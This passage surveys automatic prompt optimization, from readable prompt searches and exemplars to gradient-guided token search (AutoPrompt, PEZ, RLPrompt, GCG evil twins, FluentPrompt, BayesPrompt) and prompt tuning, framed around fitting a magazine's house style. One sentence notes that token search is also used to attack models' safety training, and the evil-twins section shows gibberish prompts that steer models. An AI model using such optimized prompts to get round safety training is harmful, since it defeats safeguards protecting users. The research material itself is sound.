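On average, exemplars beat PROSE's descriptions. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, the two were about equal, and the descriptions needed roughly a tenth as many prompt tokens. Exemplars did best when a preference governed the whole form of a text, such as writing in the style of a tweet, which the models tended to break down into smaller rules about emojis and hashtags. PROSE did best on tone, for example when the user wanted sharp criticism. In a small test with 16 people, using descriptions and exemplars together won 69% of comparisons against exemplars alone.

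PLUME also shows how much the choice of score matters. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave a model different numbers of the true preferences and checked which measure of its texts tracked the quality of this information. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, had a correlation of only −0.11 with that quality (−1 would be ideal), while GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.73. But GPT-4o had also judged the quality of the information, so using the same judge twice may explain part of the higher correlation.

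In both studies, the targets were originally written lists, so there was a description to recover. Gao and colleagues conjecture that real users' edits also follow a hidden preference that natural language can describe.

Google Cloud's commercial *Few-shot prompt optimizer* already accepts a table of prompts, the model's responses and the responses the user wanted, and returns revised system instructions. The editor could submit outlines, drafts and real articles without describing the style.

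### How much the search learns from the examples

In several methods, including TextGrad, feedback is meant to play the role that gradients play in training neural networks. A model's criticism of an output stands in for the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, and advice about the prompt stands in for the derivative with respect to the prompt. If the analogy held, the training examples would determine what the search learns. It would learn the wrong things from examples with wrong answers, and many passes over a few examples would cause overfitting.

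Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested these predictions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, puzzles about liars and arithmetic with invented operators. When they replaced the correct answers in the training examples with wrong ones, test accuracy did not drop significantly. They also saw no overfitting after ten passes over 30 examples. The chain of steps that the gradient analogy calls for did significantly better than a single request for a better prompt in only one of six comparisons.

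Their explanation is that the search mostly finds advice about format and general approach, and rarely a lesson from a particular question. One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles included the instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer. This advice was wrong for the puzzles that leave a character's honesty undetermined, but it raised accuracy because the model otherwise answered "unknown" too often.

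The study used one model and no writing tasks, and its statistical tests could reliably detect only large effects. Removing the answers altogether did hurt performance on the puzzles, so the examples had some influence there. Style may also behave differently, since every sentence of an article carries information about it, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The editor can check whether the search picked up the house style by running it again on another magazine's articles. If the resulting prompt scores just as well on the house style, the search found only general writing advice.

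### Targets that nobody has described

A simple argument suggests that searching for a readable prompt must fail for the editor, because the search covers only instructions in ordinary language. If no description captures the house style, no instruction can specify it, and trying more candidates or scoring them better won't help.

An instruction can produce a behavior without describing it, contrary to the argument's assumption. For example, "Take a deep breath" can help a model solve a math problem without describing how to solve it. If the magazine is famous, its name alone might bring out much of its style. A search could find such a phrase without anyone knowing what the style consists of. But the phrase would work only if the model had already learned to associate it with the style, which is unlikely for a small magazine.

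An imperfect description may also be good enough. GPT-4o rated the similarity of PROSE's descriptions to the true preferences at only 1.5 out of 4, yet using them produced 73% of the improvement that the true preferences did. However, each PLUME target was a short list of traits, and GPT-4o rated the texts on those traits alone. Articles written from a partial guide to the house style might have the right headlines and sentence lengths but still lack whatever makes the staff recognize an article as theirs.

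The search can also choose exemplars to include in a readable prompt, as MIPROv2 does. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's instructions alone did better than MIPROv2's prompts, and they credit this largely to newer models' improved ability to follow instructions. But when Singhal and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4o on nine reasoning tasks, MIPROv2 scored 87.3% and GEPA 87.0%. Neither comparison tested how well prompts match a style, where exemplars may help more.

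Instructions can also point the model to exemplars. One baseline in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* is a prompt to imitate the sentence structure, punctuation and tone of an attached text, without a description of these features. A search could refine the wording of such a prompt and choose the text to attach. A person could read every word of the result, but would have to work out the style from the exemplar, as the model does.

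## Searching token by token with gradients

Gradient-guided token search changes the prompt one token at a time, using the loss gradient to choose each substitution. Unlike readable prompt search, it isn't limited to instructions that a proposer writes, so it could find a phrase that gets the model to write in the house style but that no writer would have thought of. The phrase will usually be hard to read.

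### Why tokens need a special method

Gradient descent would move each prompt token's embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. But the new point would almost never be another token's embedding, and points between embeddings don't correspond to any text.

The editor gets better results by using the gradient during the search to choose which tokens to try than by training the vectors freely and replacing each one with the nearest token at the end. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing the vectors at the end badly damages even a well-trained soft prompt.

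*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how one computation can rate every token. Multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in a token's place and 0 everywhere else, gives that token's row. Unlike looking up the row directly, this multiplication is differentiable. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector contains one number for each token in the vocabulary.

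### Estimating a substitution and checking it

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, built a search on this idea. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position of the prompt. Replacing the token there changes the loss by approximately

$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g.$$

This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the slope at the old embedding continues all the way to the new one. The search repeats these steps:

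1. Run the current prompt on a batch of examples and compute $g$ at one position.
2. Estimate the effect of putting each token of the vocabulary there.
3. Shortlist the tokens with the best estimates. Shin and colleagues kept between 10 and 100.
4. Try each shortlisted token in the prompt and measure the exact loss on a separate batch.
5. Keep the best token and continue.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current loss is 4.0, $e_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0.5, -1)$. For a candidate at $(0, 1)$, the move is $(-1, 1)$ and the estimated change in loss is $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$. The exact losses below are invented.

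| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| B | (1, 1) | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Choosing by the estimates alone would select A and lower the loss by 0.4. The exact check shows that B lowers it by 1.1, and that C, which had the same estimate as B, raises it. The gradient describes the slope only near the old embedding, so estimates tend to be less reliable for tokens farther away. Here B is the closest candidate and C is the farthest.

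The estimates make the search much faster. A ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 500,000 single-token substitutions, and checking them all would take one forward pass each. Estimating the effects at one position takes about one forward and one backward pass, and the exact check adds one forward pass per shortlisted token.

Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on BERT and RoBERTa, two early models trained to fill in blanks. To classify movie reviews as positive or negative, AutoPrompt added a few tokens between the review and a blank, and chose which words in the blank would count as each answer. With the best prompt, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. BERT's accuracy was 82.3% with AutoPrompt and 63.2% with a handwritten prompt.

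Shin and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make BERT recall facts, with a separate prompt for each of 41 relations, such as a person's native language. BERT's first answer was correct for 43.3% of the facts, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts and 34.1% for the best earlier method that used one prompt per relation. The results varied widely between relations. For musicians' genres, AutoPrompt's tokens produced the right answer 55% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the handwritten "[X] plays [Y] music". For capital cities, AutoPrompt scored only 40%, compared with 74% for the handwritten "[X] is the capital of [Y]". Shin and colleagues conclude that the search is most useful when a relation is hard to specify in ordinary language, which is encouraging for the editor. However, the search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, and every answer was a single token.

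A search like this can also inflate its score by putting common answers into the prompt. Shin and colleagues prevented this in the fact experiment by excluding proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data. The editor would need a similar rule to keep the magazine's favorite subjects out of the prompt.

### Keeping continuous vectors behind the tokens

PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, instead keeps a continuous vector for each position of the prompt. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each vector, runs the model on those tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the continuous vectors. When training ends, PEZ returns the nearest tokens as the prompt.

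The continuous vectors let small steps add up. Suppose there are only two tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings at 0 and 1, and each gradient step adds 0.2. A method that returns to the nearest token after every step keeps moving from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0. PEZ keeps the 0.2 and moves on to 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1, so the prompt changes.

Most of the experiments used images. PEZ searched for a caption that matched a target image according to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. Wen and colleagues then gave the caption to an image generator as a prompt and used a larger version of CLIP to measure how similar the new image was to the target. For pictures from the web, PEZ's eight-token prompts scored 0.697. An existing tool scored 0.707, but its prompts had about 77 tokens, and it relied on a captioning model and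 more than 100,000 stored phrases. Longer prompts always matched the target image better during the search, but 16-token prompts produced the best new images.

One of these experiments resembles the editor's task. Wen and colleagues gave PEZ several images in the same style and inserted the resulting prompt into templates such as "a tiger in the style of {}". The prompt for one style contained "watercolor" and "illustration" among fragments of words. The new images look much like the samples, but the researchers show only two styles and report no score for them. The search was also easier than it would be with articles, because PEZ could compare a prompt with an image directly, without running the image generator. Fitting a prompt to the magazine's articles requires running the language model on them at every step.

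For text, "Hard Prompts Made Easy" tested PEZ only on classification. With two labeled news stories per topic, GPT-2 Large sorted 58.3% of stories correctly with no learned prompt, 70.9% with three tokens from PEZ and 74.9% with a soft prompt. With four stories per topic, PEZ reached 74.2% and the soft prompt 79.9%. Restricting the prompt to real tokens lowered accuracy by about four to six points compared with the soft prompt.

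### Learning from rewards alone

AutoPrompt and PEZ need gradients from the model that will use the prompt. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a second, much smaller model to write prompts. This second model, called the policy, is a frozen 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a small trainable network inserted. It assigns a probability to each possible next token of the prompt.

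The policy, a small network, writes a prompt one token at a time, and the main model uses the prompt on some examples. A scoring function turns the results into a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that prompts with high rewards become more likely. The main model only has to produce outputs or probabilities. After training, Deng and colleagues discard the policy and keep the prompt.

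Rewards can be hard to learn from. Easy inputs give high rewards with almost any prompt, so Deng and colleagues compare each prompt's reward with the rewards of other prompts on the same input. In classification, a prompt may also get high rewards by pushing the model toward one answer for every input. To discourage this, the researchers give a much larger reward when the correct label is the most probable one.

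They tested RLPrompt on RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class. Over seven classification tasks, mostly about the sentiment of reviews, average accuracy was as follows:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 56.7% |
| Handwritten prompt | 68.6% |
| Soft prompt, five vectors | 69.2% |
| One exemplar per class | 72.2% |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 75.8% |

AutoPrompt did worse than a handwritten prompt here, although it had beaten handwritten prompts on movie reviews when it had thousands of examples. Deng and colleagues blame its approximate gradient estimates, which make training unstable when there are few examples. RLPrompt's lead over the exemplars is small, and Deng and colleagues used only one exemplar per class out of the 16 available.

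RLPrompt's reward can be any score, so it can rate text that the model writes from scratch, which likelihood can't do. In one experiment, GPT-2-xl rewrote lines between Shakespeare's English and modern English, with 100 training examples of each style. The reward combined a classifier's rating of the style with a measure of how much meaning remained. The learned prompts scored 26.7 on a combined measure of style, meaning and fluency, compared with 22.2 for handwritten prompts and 17.7 for random tokens. They did better than handwritten prompts on style but kept less of the meaning. For the editor, the reward could come from a classifier trained to recognize the magazine's writing.

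Many of RLPrompt's prompts look like gibberish. One prompt for changing the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Yet the prompts often worked on models other than the one used to find them. Deng and colleagues trained two-token prompts for movie reviews on seven models and tried each on all the others. Prompts trained on GPT-2-medium reached 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, compared with 90.7% for prompts trained on RoBERTa-large itself. Prompts transferred less well to a smaller model. Those trained on GPT-2-large reached 69.6% on GPT-2-small, compared with 80.5% for prompts trained on GPT-2-small.

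Deng and colleagues suggest that the models share structures that do not follow human language. For sentiment, though, ordinary meaning may be part of the explanation. They found that the prompts often contained emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "downright", which any of the models could have learned to associate with strong opinions. With "Absolutely" alone as the prompt, RoBERTa-large classified 91.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.5% for the full five-token prompts. But familiar words do not explain the result for news topics, where the meaningless string "imentariesariesaryary" reached about 80% accuracy.

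### Recent uses

People also use gradient-guided token search to attack models' safety training. But several recent papers apply it to harmless problems, on models that are newer than BERT and GPT-2 but still small.

Cardoso and colleagues search for text that strongly activates one chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to find out what the direction represents. The usual method is to run the model over a large collection of text and look at the passages with the highest activations. A search can build an example for a single direction without processing the whole collection, and can separate features that happen to occur together in the collected text.

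*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) uses token search to edit one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different word later. In a story about a hiker, changing the sentence to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear" made the model more likely to predict "injured" than "triumphant". In another story, the model had to call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search achieved this in an unintended way, by inserting nonsense about shingles, fever and headaches that made "rash" likely in its medical sense.

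*GREATERPROMPT* (2025), a prompt optimization toolkit, uses gradients to optimize prompts for tasks that require reasoning. A small model writes out its reasoning, the program computes the loss on the final answer, and the gradient passes back through the reasoning to the candidate prompt tokens. The toolkit offers this method mainly for small models, which often give poor verbal feedback on their own prompts.

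*BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) comes closest to the editor's problem because it fits prompts for Qwen2.5-7B to pairs of inputs and outputs. It starts with prompts from APE, which searches over readable prompts, and uses gradients to propose substitutions, with a loss term that favors fluent prompts. Over 24 simple tasks with six examples each, average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, with gains on 13 tasks and losses on nine. Most of the average gain came from one task, finding the second letter of a word. APE's prompt for it had drifted toward the second-to-last letter, and correcting this raised accuracy from 10% to 63%.

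All 24 tasks have short descriptions, so the result mainly shows that token search can repair a flawed instruction, not that it can find a prompt for a style nobody has described. Fitting the six examples better also didn't always improve the answers. On a task of picking out the animals in a list, the loss fell by more than half, but accuracy fell from 81% to 49%.

### Local optima

A search that changes one token at a time can stop at a local optimum, where no single substitution improves the prompt even though a better prompt exists. Suppose the editor's prompt contains "in brief" and "at length" would work better. Getting there takes two substitutions. If both intermediate phrases, "at brief" and "in length", are worse than the original, a search that accepts only improvements will never reach "at length". Graham and colleagues identify this as a central weakness of token search and counter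 it by having a language model periodically rewrite the candidates, which changes several tokens at once.

Zhou and Ou show this problem with a famous poem by Li Bai. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the title and the fourth line, and had the search try to recover the third line between them. The search started from the first line, about moonlight before the bed. A run with a single chain of substitutions never changed that line, even though the method sometimes accepts a substitution that raises the loss.

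They then ran nine chains at once. Chains at higher "temperatures" more readily accept substitutions that make the prompt worse, so they explore more widely, and neighboring chains can swap prompts. This version found the correct line, in which the poet looks up at the moon. The missing text was only six tokens long and the model had already learned the poem, so a prompt for an unfamiliar style could be much harder to find.

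The result also depends on where the search begins. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) tested methods including PEZ and two AutoPrompt-style searches on the answers to 371 factual questions. The methods searched for questions that would lead Llama-3.2-1B to those answers. Searches that began with random tokens produced mostly gibberish. All three methods produced more fluent text when they started from a question written by a model trained to work backward from answers, but the text from PEZ and the search without a fluency term was still far less natural than real questions. The editor could likewise start the search from a draft style guide.

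Cardoso and colleagues found that prompts optimized in parallel often ended with very different losses, so their method uses part of its computation to choose starting prompts. It builds several separate groups of prompts from likely next tokens and guarantees each group a place in the search, so that the others aren't dropped when one does well early. This worked better than the earlier methods they tested, but it requires running several searches to get one good result.

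### The cost of a run

Reported running times vary widely because the models and tasks differ. Shin and colleagues needed two days on eight graphics processors to try different settings for movie reviews. Wen and colleagues report that each run with a few news stories took about five minutes. Deng and colleagues needed between 1.5 and 4 hours on one processor for classification, and between 10 hours and a day for rewriting text, where the model has to generate sentences to be scored. Cardoso and colleagues needed about 80 seconds to search for one direction in Gemma 2 2B.

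The editor's search would take more compute than most of these because the articles average 400 tokens. Checking one substitution on all 50 articles means processing 20,000 tokens. Checking 100 shortlisted tokens at each step therefore takes two million, and 1,000 steps take two billion. Using five articles per step would reduce this tenfold, but the search would then sometimes keep a token that suits only those five.

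Running several chains multiplies the computation again. In Zhou and Ou's main experiment, eight chains each made 1,000 attempts to replace each of 20 tokens in most prompts, for a total of 160,000 attempted substitutions per task. They report that a run takes roughly ten times as long as APE. Since APE also supplied their starting prompts, this time would be added to that of a readable search. They consider the editor worthwhile only if the prompt will be used many times, has to be very reliable, or starts out with errors that a search could fix.

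### Dependence on one tokenizer

The search chooses from the vocabulary of one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Another model's tokenizer may split the same text differently and may lack some of the selected tokens. The prompt can change even on the original model if someone copies it as text. For example, if the search puts the token "day" directly after "to", the tokenizer will probably encode the copied text as the single token "today". A careful search would convert each candidate to text and back to tokens before scoring it.

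This limits what RLPrompt's transfer results show. GPT-2 and RoBERTa divide text into tokens in the same way, so prompts moved between them kept the same tokens. Wen and colleagues tested a harder case by moving PEZ's movie-review prompts from GPT-2 Large to a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, which has a different tokenizer. Accuracy rose from 52.8% without the learned prompts to 63.3% with them. On OPT-6.7B, a larger model that splits text as GPT-2 does, it rose from 58.7% to 72.4%. The models differ in other ways too, so the tokenizer may not explain the smaller gain on T5.

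A comparison between two models can depend on how they split words into tokens. To compare BERT with RoBERTa on factual questions, Shin and colleagues had to drop every fact whose answer was not a single token in both. An editor who expects to change models could score each candidate on several models during the search, or run the search again after each change of model.

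## What readability costs in optimized text prompts

Token search often returns gibberish prompts that work. They may work better than any readable prompt could, or the search may just find them first. The editor would have good reason to accept an unreadable prompt only if no readable one would work as well.

If $L(c)$ is the loss of prompt $c$ on the 50 articles, then the cost of readability is

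$$\min_{c \in R} L(c) \;-\; \min_{c \in V} L(c),$$

where $V$ contains every string of tokens up to some length and $R$ contains the readable ones. Every readable prompt is also in $V$, so the cost can't be negative. But nobody can calculate either minimum, because there are far too many strings to try. Experiments compare the best prompts that two searches happened to find, so a poor result for readable prompts may only mean that the search for them was poor.

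### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable strings that have the same effect as a readable prompt. They compared the responses that the two prompts produce, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big].$$

Here $p^*$ is the readable prompt, $p$ is the candidate, and $d$ is a response that the model generates from $p^*$. The divergence is zero if each response is equally likely under both prompts, and positive otherwise. For example, suppose the model answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each under the readable prompt, and with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the candidate. The divergence is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}$, or about 0.22.

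Melamed and colleagues estimated the divergence from 100 sampled responses per prompt. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so minimizing the estimate means finding the prompt that makes the sampled responses most probable. The editor has the same problem, but also has outlines.

The experiment used 100 instructions from a public dataset and Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. GPT-4 read the responses to each instruction and suggested prompts that could have produced them. The researchers then ran GCG, a token search similar to AutoPrompt, starting either from arbitrary tokens or from one of GPT-4's suggestions. One instruction gave these results:

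| Prompt | Source | KL divergence |
|---|---|---:|
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | Original | 0 |
| How can I aerate soil in my garden? | GPT-4 | 19.4 |
| Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | Token search | 3.7 |

In a 100-token response, a divergence of 3.7 means each token is typically about 4% more probable with the original prompt than with the unreadable one. For GPT-4's suggestion, the difference is about 21%. Across all 100 instructions, the search that started from a suggestion beat GPT-4's suggestions in 92% of comparisons, while the search that started from arbitrary tokens beat them in only 54%.

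The comparison gives the search an advantage, because GPT-4 got no feedback on how well its guesses worked in Vicuna. GPT-4's suggestion about soil also leaves out the request for two ways. The unreadable prompt seems to keep that request, since it contains "két", which is Hungarian for "two". So the readable prompt may have done worse because it was a less accurate guess, not because it was readable.

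Many of the unreadable prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated whether each response faithfully answered the original instruction, and gave the top rating to 71 of Vicuna's 100 responses, 75 of Gemini Pro's, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Words in the prompts such as "aerate soil" probably explain part of this transfer. In the Pythia family, prompts transferred better from a larger model to a smaller one than the other way round. Prompts fitted to the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter one, while prompts fitted to the larger model averaged 19.7 on it and 18.0 on the smaller one. Deng and colleagues found the opposite with RLPrompt.

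### Trying to make the twins readable

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of getting more readable prompts. The first added a fluency penalty to the loss. This penalty grows as the prompt becomes less probable as text. Prompts found without the penalty matched the original better in 70% of comparisons. The second limited the search to tokens that occurred in a collection of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This made no statistically significant difference to how well the prompts matched the original.

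Neither change made the prompts readable, so the experiment compared unreadable prompts with slightly more fluent but still unreadable ones. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", the search with a fluency penalty returned "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx".

The study can't show that readable prompts must match the examples less well, because its design guarantees a readable prompt that matches perfectly. Each original instruction is readable and has a divergence of zero, the lowest possible value. A perfect search with a fluency penalty would have found the original, or a prompt with an equally good combination of match and fluency. The actual search changed one token at a time and got stuck before reaching such a prompt.

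Some of the gibberish comes from how the search works. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the tokens that remained. The search had to fill all ten positions even when fewer would have been enough, so it probably filled some with junk. But the shortened prompts still weren't sentences, so the fixed length explains only part of the gibberish.

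The search may also favor rare tokens. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that optimized prompts use more tokens that are rare in the training data than natural prompts do. The paper suggests that these tokens may produce stronger signals during the search because models have learned less about them.

Garbled instructions can work about as well as readable ones for fine-tuning a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three models on garbled versions of a set of instructions and compared them with models fine-tuned on the originals. The models trained on garbled versions won between 47% and 52% of the comparisons.

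### FluentPrompt

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, got a better result with a fluency penalty. Their method, FluentPrompt, minimizes a loss that combines task error with how improbable the prompt is as text. Each step moves the prompt's embeddings along the gradient, adds random noise, and replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. The noise shrinks over time and helps the method find a variety of prompts.

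They tested it on GPT-2 Large with two sentiment tasks and one task of sorting news by topic. Average accuracy with ten-token prompts was as follows:

| Task | No learned prompt | Search without fluency penalty | Search with fluency penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Movie reviews | 66.5% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 75.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 49.7% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

Every prompt the search found with the penalty was also available to the search without it. The higher accuracy with the penalty therefore suggests that the search without it missed better prompts or chose ones that fit the training examples too closely. On Amazon reviews, the search without the penalty did no better than using no learned prompt. Shi and colleagues also tried five strengths of the penalty and reported the best, which may account for a little of the difference.

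The penalty made the prompts more fluent, but most were still hard to read. Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each position. With the penalty, typical perplexity on movie reviews fell from about 900,000 to 19,000. One of the most fluent prompts, the five-token `Kubrick, "The Shining`, had a perplexity of 13 and classified 87.5% of movie reviews correctly, nearly the same as the 87.6% for a gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million.

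Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with an unusual word had the highest. A search that minimizes perplexity may therefore favor repetitive or very simple prompts.

When Wen and colleagues added a fluency penalty to PEZ, its accuracy on movie reviews barely changed, going from 88.12% to 88.05%. Prompts made with the penalty did slightly better on four other models, but the differences were within the margin of error. However, none of the methods they compared produced coherent English on these tasks, so the result shows only that a small gain in fluency did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

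### BayesPrompt

Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that we should expect gibberish from a search that minimizes only the loss, because many different strings can make the same answer probable and the loss doesn't favor the readable ones. They call the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a single sensible solution. Rakotonirina and colleagues found something similar in their shortened prompts, where they could individually replace 76% of the tokens with at least one other token without changing the continuation.

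The proposed solution is a prior, a probability assigned to each prompt before considering the answer. A language model can supply it, because it gives natural text a much higher probability than gibberish. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\,P(q).$$

Suppose a natural question gives the answer a probability of 0.3 and a gibberish string gives it 0.9, so the gibberish has the lower loss. But if the prior is $10^{-15}$ for the question and $10^{-50}$ for the gibberish, the posterior favors the question by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{34}$.

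BayesPrompt samples questions from this posterior. It starts with a question from a model trained to generate questions from answers, then repeatedly proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior enough to offset any bias in the proposals, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't. Unlike the other methods, it can change the length of the prompt.

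For the 371 factual questions, a language model judged which method's question would most naturally lead to the target answer. It chose BayesPrompt's 329 times, PEZ's 23 times, GCG's 13 times and that of GCG with a fluency penalty 6 times. BayesPrompt's questions scored mostly between 0.9 and 1.0 for grammar, while the other methods' scores peaked between 0.4 and 0.5.

The sampler contributes less than these numbers suggest. The other methods started from random tokens, and the judge had instructions to consider naturalness and non-English characters. When GCG with a fluency penalty started from the same point as BayesPrompt, it came close to BayesPrompt on both fluency and the answer's probability. The starting point and the prior together seem to matter more than the sampling method.

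BayesPrompt's questions also made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did, while GCG without a penalty often found gibberish that made them more probable. So gibberish sometimes gets a lower loss than a natural question. It may not get a lower loss than every readable prompt, though, since an instruction to reply "Roger Federer" might make that answer more probable than either the gibberish or the question does.

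The prior would have less influence on the editor's search than in the BayesPrompt experiment, because each target there was a short answer and the editor has about 20,000 tokens of articles. Based on the perplexities that Shi and colleagues report, a ten-token gibberish prompt has a log prior about 112 lower than a fluent one. The gibberish could make up for this by raising the probability of each article token by only 0.6%. To get a readable prompt, the editor would have to give the prior more weight than Bayes' rule does, and so choose how much fit to give up for readability. A stronger prior may also protect against overfitting.

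### Fluent, accurate and effective

A fluent prompt can still mislead its reader. The editor wants a prompt that reads like ordinary language, describes what it makes the model do, and produces the house style. A prompt can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Prompt and intended result | Fluent? | Describes the result? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name two ways to aerate soil.", to get such a list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
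| "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", for the same result | No | Partly | Largely |
| `Kubrick, "The Shining`, to classify movie reviews | Yes | No | Yes |
| "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", to get the answer "Sebastian Vettel" | Partly | No | No, the model answered "Lewis Hamilton" |

One of the prompts that FluentPrompt found for Amazon reviews is more misleading than the one about Kubrick. It consists of the word "scathing", a period, two line breaks and a quotation mark. It raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.1%, although a reader would expect it to make the model call every review negative.

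A language model can favor one label before it is given a review, and Shi and colleagues suggest that prompts may have such unexpected effects by offsetting this bias. For example, a negative word in the prompt may offset a bias toward "positive". To test this, they gave the model a neutral sentence, such as "This is a movie review", and measured how evenly it divided its probability between the labels. Prompts that led to a more even division also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.61 for movie reviews, 0.75 for Amazon reviews and 0.43 for news topics. The most effective prompts also tended to be about the subject of the task, but none stated the task. Shi and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-2 Large hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

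A fluency penalty can't fix this problem because it measures only how probable the prompt is as text. If a token search gave the editor the fluent phrase "a letter from the coast", colleagues could read it but wouldn't know which features of the house style it produced or how to correct it. To check whether the prompt describes its effects, someone would have to predict them from its wording and compare the predictions with actual drafts.

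### Evidence of a real cost

The best evidence that making prompts readable makes them less effective comes from Deng and colleagues. They had GPT-2-xl rewrite restaurant and business reviews to change their sentiment while keeping the rest of the content. Restricting RLPrompt to fluent prompts reduced the prompts' perplexity from 254,000 to 82, producing prompts such as "I love my life (". But the score for preserving content fell from 72.1 to 52.4, and overall performance dropped sharply.

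Much of this loss probably comes from a weak search. Three handwritten prompts averaged 64.2 for content, so the restricted search missed readable prompts that people had already found. The handwritten prompts still scored only 53.4 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency, compared with 61.4 for unrestricted RLPrompt. Readability may lower performance, but three prompts are a small sample and their scores varied widely. GPT-2-xl also wasn't trained to follow instructions, so readable instructions may work better on current models.

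Among prompts written by language models, better readability seems to reduce performance only a little. Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the readability of optimized prompts from 0 to 2. PrefPO's prompts averaged 1.87 and TextGrad's averaged 1.23. The share of prompts that met every requirement in 20 out of 20 attempts was 82.4% for PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad, a difference well within the margin of error. People who rated a small sample also found PrefPO's prompts more readable, though they often disagreed.

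The evil twins and FluentPrompt experiments, by contrast, mainly show that the searches were weak. In the first, a perfect readable prompt existed, but the search did not find it. In the second, the search did better with a fluency penalty than without one.

Requiring a readable prompt could still worsen the editor's results, since no prompt produced the magazine's articles. Melamed and colleagues propose fitting a prompt to a person's emails so that a model can write new ones in the same style, but they didn't test this. The editor could find the best style guide they can by searching only readable prompts, then let a token search modify it without a fluency penalty. If the modified guide does no better on articles kept out of the search, the editor can keep the readable one. If it does much better, a better search for readable prompts may still achieve some of the gain.

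## Training input vectors that correspond to no word

Token search can use only the vectors in the embedding table, but the model can process any vector of the right length. If the prompt doesn't have to be made of words, gradient descent can adjust its vectors directly, with no shortlist of tokens to check.

### Prompt tuning

Lester and colleagues proposed the simplest version, prompt tuning. For the editor, it would work as follows:

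1. Choose a prompt length, such as 20 positions, and create a trainable vector for each position, with as many numbers as a token embedding.
2. Look up the embeddings of an outline and put the trainable vectors in front of them.
3. Run the frozen model on this sequence and compute the loss on the tokens of the matching article.
4. Pass the gradient back through the model to the trainable vectors, and change only those.
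5. Repeat with other articles, and stop when the loss on held-out articles stops falling.

Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step and kept the version that did best on separate data. With only 50 articles, the same schedule would repeat each one 19,200 times, so the editor would have to stop much earlier.

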